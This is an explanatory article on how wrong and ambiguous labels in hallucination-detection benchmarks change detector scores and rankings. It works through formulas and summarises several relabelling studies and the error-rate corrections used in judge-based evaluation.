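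Label errors distort scores other than accuracy more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 translations are hallucinations and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. About 19 good translations are then labelled as hallucinations, along with about 29 real ones. A perfect detector still has an accuracy of 98%, but its measured recall is only about 60% because the 19 good translations it correctly doesn't flag count as misses.

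### When the errors favour one detector

Let $q$ be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the detector makes the same mistake as the label. It gains a mark on each of these and loses one on each of the other wrongly labelled items, so

$$m = p + (2q-1)e$$

With independent errors, $q$ equals $1-p$ and this becomes the earlier formula. A detector that repeats more than half of the label errors scores above its true accuracy. Here are two detectors tested on 1,000 outputs, 67 of them wrongly labelled:

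| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs it judges correctly | 950 | 900 |
| Wrong labels it repeats | 3 | 40 |
| Wrong labels it contradicts | 64 | 27 |
| Outputs counted as correct | 889 | 913 |

A is better by 5 points but loses by 2.4.

A detector can repeat the errors in test labels without ever seeing those labels. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators excuse one bad sentence in a long summary. If so, a detector that averages sentence scores will make the same mistake, and they point out that it can top a ranking without being a stricter checker. Training on labels from the same annotators can have a similar effect. On TRIVIA+, flawed training labels lowered a detector's score by only a few points, but the test labels were clean. When the test labels share the flaws, learning them may raise the detector's score.

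*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* rechecked 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets, including BEGIN and the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues. GPT-4 and PaLM2, an older Google model, labelled the examples jointly. Where their label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either label. They changed 21.2% of the BEGIN labels and 16.9% of the BBC summary labels. In BEGIN, "She is the nominee in 2016" had been rejected, probably wrongly, since the snippet describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year.

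The table gives results for three of the nine detectors tested. The ranks are by AUROC.

| Detector | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, first trained on inference data | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DeBERTa without that training | 2 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Both versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, had been trained on other examples from these datasets with their original labels. About 13% of the labels changed across the four datasets. By the formula above, the lower-ranked DeBERTa repeated about 60% of the label errors and GPT-4 only about 12%. The researchers suggest that DeBERTa had learned to underestimate how often outputs are faithful. Among the examples with changed labels, 58% were faithful, but the lower-ranked DeBERTa classed only 36% as faithful.

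The relabelling also favoured GPT-4, because every changed label moved towards the answer that GPT-4 and PaLM2 had given, and any error those two shared with the original annotators went uncorrected. Part of GPT-4's rise therefore comes from the method. The better DeBERTa model still leads on accuracy.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous items in 14 datasets

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separated wrong labels from ambiguous ones. They drew on 14 datasets, including RAGTruth and TofuEval, in which each item pairs a document with a statement that it either supports or does not. A language model first discarded statements too vague or subjective to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." After the researchers had also removed near-copies of the documents and balanced the labels, 1,749 items remained. They then looked for problems in three steps:

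1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and explained their verdicts. At least one of them contradicted the label on 40% of the items.
2. Three LLM judges checked whether the explanations were complete, coherent and soundly reasoned. This left 344 items with an explanation that passed all three checks.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these items with the model's explanation. They answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable.

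When both researchers saw nothing debatable in an item, it counted as mislabelled if they both accepted the model's reasoning and as a model error if they both rejected it. The rest counted as ambiguous after a second round to catch the researchers' own mistakes. There were 117 mislabelled items (6.7%), 159 ambiguous items (9.1%) and 68 model errors.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Source of the doubt |
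|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | the document is incomplete or indirect, for example when only the statement gives someone's full name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | a phrase or sentence is vague or has several readings |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | the reader needs an outside fact, such as that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | the label depends on how much rounding is acceptable, as with 1,000 for 1,000.3 |
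| Other | 2.5% | |

Output (b), "The clinic is in the north of England", would be knowledge ambiguity. Output (c), "The clinic treats nearly 5,000 patients a year", could be numerical because of "nearly" or linguistic because of "patients". Seo and colleagues labelled each item with only its main cause, although several can apply at once.

The counts are lower bounds for these 1,749 items. Nobody read the roughly 1,050 items on which all four models agreed with the label, so any error the models shared with the annotators would have been missed. Disputed items whose explanations failed the judges' checks also went unread, although a model can reach the right verdict by bad reasoning. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the 16% total to the original datasets, because the study used filtered and rebalanced versions. In a separate test, the filter kept only 15 of 100 RAGTruth statements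 and 29 of 100 from each half of TofuEval.

The two readers' initial answers matched on only 52.4% of the 344 items. They spent around four minutes on each item, which suggests that many were hard to settle even with careful reading. Disagreement was one reason to call an item ambiguous, so the count of 159 ambiguous items depends partly on who read each item. The count of 117 mislabelled items is firmer because two people had to agree on each, though both had read a model-generated argument against the label before deciding.

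### How the cleaning changed the order

Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items, removed the ambiguous ones and compared detectors' scores before and after these changes. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, with ranks among nine detectors in brackets. The last column uses the original labels.

| Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
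|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth after cleaning, although its score rose. The order from fourth to sixth means little, because MiniCheck was half a point behind fourth place and level with sixth to one decimal place, and a difference of about a point could easily be chance with some 1,590 items. Its drop relative to o1, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 behind, is more substantial.

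The scores on the ambiguous items help explain this. Guessing would give a macro F1 of about 50, so o1's 9.4 means it contradicted nearly all the labels. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, but the way the items were selected would produce low scores by itself. An item could enter this group only if a strong language model had contradicted its label, and other strong models will often give the same verdict. MiniCheck matched the labels more often, so removing the items raised its score less.

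Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but that does not remove it completely, since o1 comes from the same company as two of them. The prompt affects scores here about as much as the labels do. Adding nine worked examples raised GPT-4o's score on the cleaned items from 83.3 to 87.3.

### Relabelling SummEval and QAGS

Atasoy and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to recheck TRUE's strict faithful-or-unfaithful versions of SummEval and the CNN/Daily Mail half of QAGS. They required each model to explain its verdict and quote any hallucinated words. If the two verdicts and the original label did not all match, two people reviewed the summary.

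| Detector | QAGS, original | QAGS, relabelled | SummEval, original | SummEval, relabelled (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.96% | 90.21% | 88.66% | 91.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.66% | 96.17% | 86.89% | 90.69% |

The rankings did not change, but Gemini's lead on QAGS grew from under two points to about six. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models on 71% of the QAGS summaries and 87% of the SummEval ones.

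The gains are probably overestimated. The two reviewers had co-written the paper, and they saw the original label and both models' explanations before deciding. Subbiah and colleagues found that suggestions from GPT-4 could persuade people to flag faithful summaries, and the same could have happened here. The reviewers also worked from their own definitions of hallucination, without shared guidelines.

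If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority of five: the original label, one from each of the two models and one from each reviewer. When both models disagreed with the original label, the final label was therefore always the models' label. But this rule cannot have settled many cases, because the reviewers initially disagreed on only 5 of the 41 disputed QAGS summaries and 17 of the 100 they reviewed from SummEval.

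Atasoy and colleagues reviewed the first 100 of SummEval's 242 disputed summaries and assumed that the other 142 would divide in the same proportions, so the relabelled scores for SummEval are estimates. Because they did not choose the 100 at random, the rest could divide differently. As in the study by Seo and colleagues, nobody checked the summaries on which the models and the label agreed.

The blind relabelling in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* makes it more likely that the original labels understate what language models can do, but it does not confirm the size of the gains on SummEval and QAGS.

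### Corrections in opposite directions

Two efforts to relabel similar data moved the labels in opposite directions, which suggests that relabelling does not simply reveal the correct labels. Atasoy and colleagues' relabelling raised the share of hallucinated summaries from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. Seo and colleagues relabelled a sample from AggreFact-CNN, a collection that includes many SummEval summaries, and the number of unfaithful items fell from 47 to 21, partly because 12 items became ambiguous but mainly because others became faithful.

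The samples are different, so both corrections could be right. But the people and models checking the labels also differed in how readily they judged text unfaithful. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers chose "hallucinated" for 73% of the disputed SummEval summaries and 83% of the QAGS ones. The models that Seo and colleagues tested without examples mostly leaned towards accepting statements, and o1 accepted about 85% of the ambiguous ones. A lenient screening model will mainly dispute "unfaithful" labels, and a strict one "faithful" labels.

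Stricter relabelling of RAGTruth has found many more hallucinations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, had a language model audit the labels on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. The model flagged 1,546 labels as disputed, and two of the researchers reviewed them. The revised labels contained 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the originals. An earlier relabelling of 408 responses, RAGTruth++, had raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, correctly detecting one of the missing spans would have counted as a false positive. VISTA's relabelling of dialogue turns was also stricter than the original labelling, though partly because it used different rules.

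Of these studies, only Yu and colleagues' checked labels that the audit had agreed with. In a random sample of 70 such responses, they found more than 98% of the labels correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be several per cent.

They also built one of the detectors they tested, and it came first on both relabelled sets. It applies the same strict standard as their labels, so an independent team's relabelling would be a fairer test. The detector did better with GLM-4.7 on RAGTruth++ (F1 of 0.89, against 0.78 with GPT-4o mini), but better with GPT-4o mini on the larger set (0.85 against 0.80). The larger set also includes descriptions written from structured data, so the labels may not be the only reason the models' order changed.

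### From detector errors to comparisons between models

When a detector supplies the labels for a leaderboard, its mistakes affect the scores of the models that wrote the outputs. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five detectors on 11 datasets with human labels. The best two, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of MiniCheck, had similar average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often flagged different claims. Splitting RAGTruth into four parts brought the number of datasets to 14. On five of these, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either detector were flagged by both.

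Two detectors with equal balanced accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On TofuEval's interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points, while another version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. For whole summaries, which count as unsupported if they contain even one unsupported claim, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

Godbole and Jia then compared pairs of models on the eight datasets with outputs from at least six models. A detector's result was wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong for 26% of pairs on average and MiniCheck for 20%. No detector reversed a significant difference.

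These errors affect some models' scores more than others. The detectors tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source, and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from it. A model that paraphrases well can therefore appear less faithful than one that copies. On the recent news in RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models but only 0.8 points for large ones.

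A formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unfaithful outputs, $s$ the share of these that the detector catches and $t$ the share of faithful outputs that it passes. The reported rate is

$$r = s\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta)$$

This is the ceiling formula with a separate error rate for each label. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the unfaithful outputs from each of two models, but wrongly flags 5% of the first model's faithful outputs and 15% of the second's, because the second paraphrases more.

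| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 15% | 10% |
| Reported rate | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| Rate after a shared correction | 8.9% | 16.4% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for $\theta$ with error rates measured on a human-labelled sample. This works if the rates are correct for each model. The last row uses the average false-alarm rate, 10%, for both models, so the correction widens the false gap between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about sharing error rates in this way.

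Godbole and Jia had similar trouble with RAGTruth. They measured one detector's error rates on a single model's outputs and used them to correct the estimates for the other five models. This increased the estimates' average error on three of the four parts of the dataset. A simpler method, choosing the detector's cut-off score so that its rate for the first model matched the human annotators' rate, helped on all four. For answers based on web passages, it reduced the average error from 14.4 points to 3.4.

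They acknowledge that their results assume the human labels are accurate. The detectors generally estimated higher error rates on RAGTruth than the human labels showed, but Yu and colleagues later found that its annotators had missed many hallucinations, so some of the difference may have been real errors.

### Cleaning a benchmark or keeping the disputed items

Plain mistakes, such as a label that rejects "She is the nominee in 2016", should be corrected. Removing ambiguous items also has advantages, since a detector's score on them may only show whether it follows the same convention as the annotators. In the study by Seo and colleagues, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the cleaned items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

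Correcting labels may matter less for a broad ranking than for the top places. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image classification, accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. But Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept their order. The study ranked 103 models of varying quality, and most pairs were far apart in quality. Hallucination studies often compare a handful of close competitors, so corrections may change their order more easily.

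Removing every disputed item would leave a much easier test. Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.46 on TRIVIA+ items with three independent votes, so a benchmark like it would lose many items. Those left would also be less like real use, where people write ambiguous sentences and expect a detector to handle them.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose keeping such items but asking annotators to select every label they consider reasonable. Someone who sees two readings of output (c) can then choose both "faithful" and "unfaithful". When forced to choose one label, people and models may pick different ones even if they agree that the output is ambiguous. In a test with five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen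 by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. Toxicity is probably more subjective than faithfulness, so the loss could be smaller for hallucination benchmarks.

Scoring disputed items separately seems better than deleting them or mixing them with the rest. Seo and colleagues made this possible by releasing their ambiguous items as a separate set. On that set, o1 accepted about 85% of the statements and MiniCheck 56%. Someone checking medical summaries might prefer MiniCheck for doubtful cases because it is more cautious, even though it ranks lower on the clear ones.
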